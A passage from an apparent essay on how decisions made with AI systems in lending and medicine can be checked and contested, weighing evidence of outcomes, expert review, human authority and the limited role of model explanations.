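| Authority | Adoption | A record that the bank approved the decision | The doctor's signed prescription |
| Authority | Official text | The lending policy in force that day | The current guideline, from its publisher |
| Authority | Named decision-maker | The loan officer who can reverse the refusal | The doctor responsible for the patient |

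Each kind of evidence for correctness has gaps. Outcomes take time to appear, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An independent measurement may establish one fact, such as who owes a debt, without showing whether the whole decision is correct. Experts disagree, as the doctors who graded HealthBench answers did. The reviewer should therefore ask more than one expert, and have them judge the case before they see the AI's explanation because it might persuade them.

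Evidence of authority can also be misleading. A loan officer who accepts every score within seconds has adopted the scores without judging them. The reviewer should check whether the named person has the time, information and power to decide differently, and whether that person ever does.

### Explanations still help to find errors

The strongest reply is that people would miss many errors without explanations. Developers who learn that their model rewards an applicant for requesting 38 more marks know that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know whose decision to change. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such conflicts can be a starting point for contesting a decision. Anyone at Air Canada who had compared the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to could have caught the mistake before Moffatt bought a ticket.

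The reply is right that an explanation can show where to start looking for errors. The attribution for card balances can help the refused applicant find the debt that isn't hers. But the lender still has to confirm whose debt it is. Even if the corrected score falls below the cut-off, she gets the loan only if someone with the authority to do so approves it.
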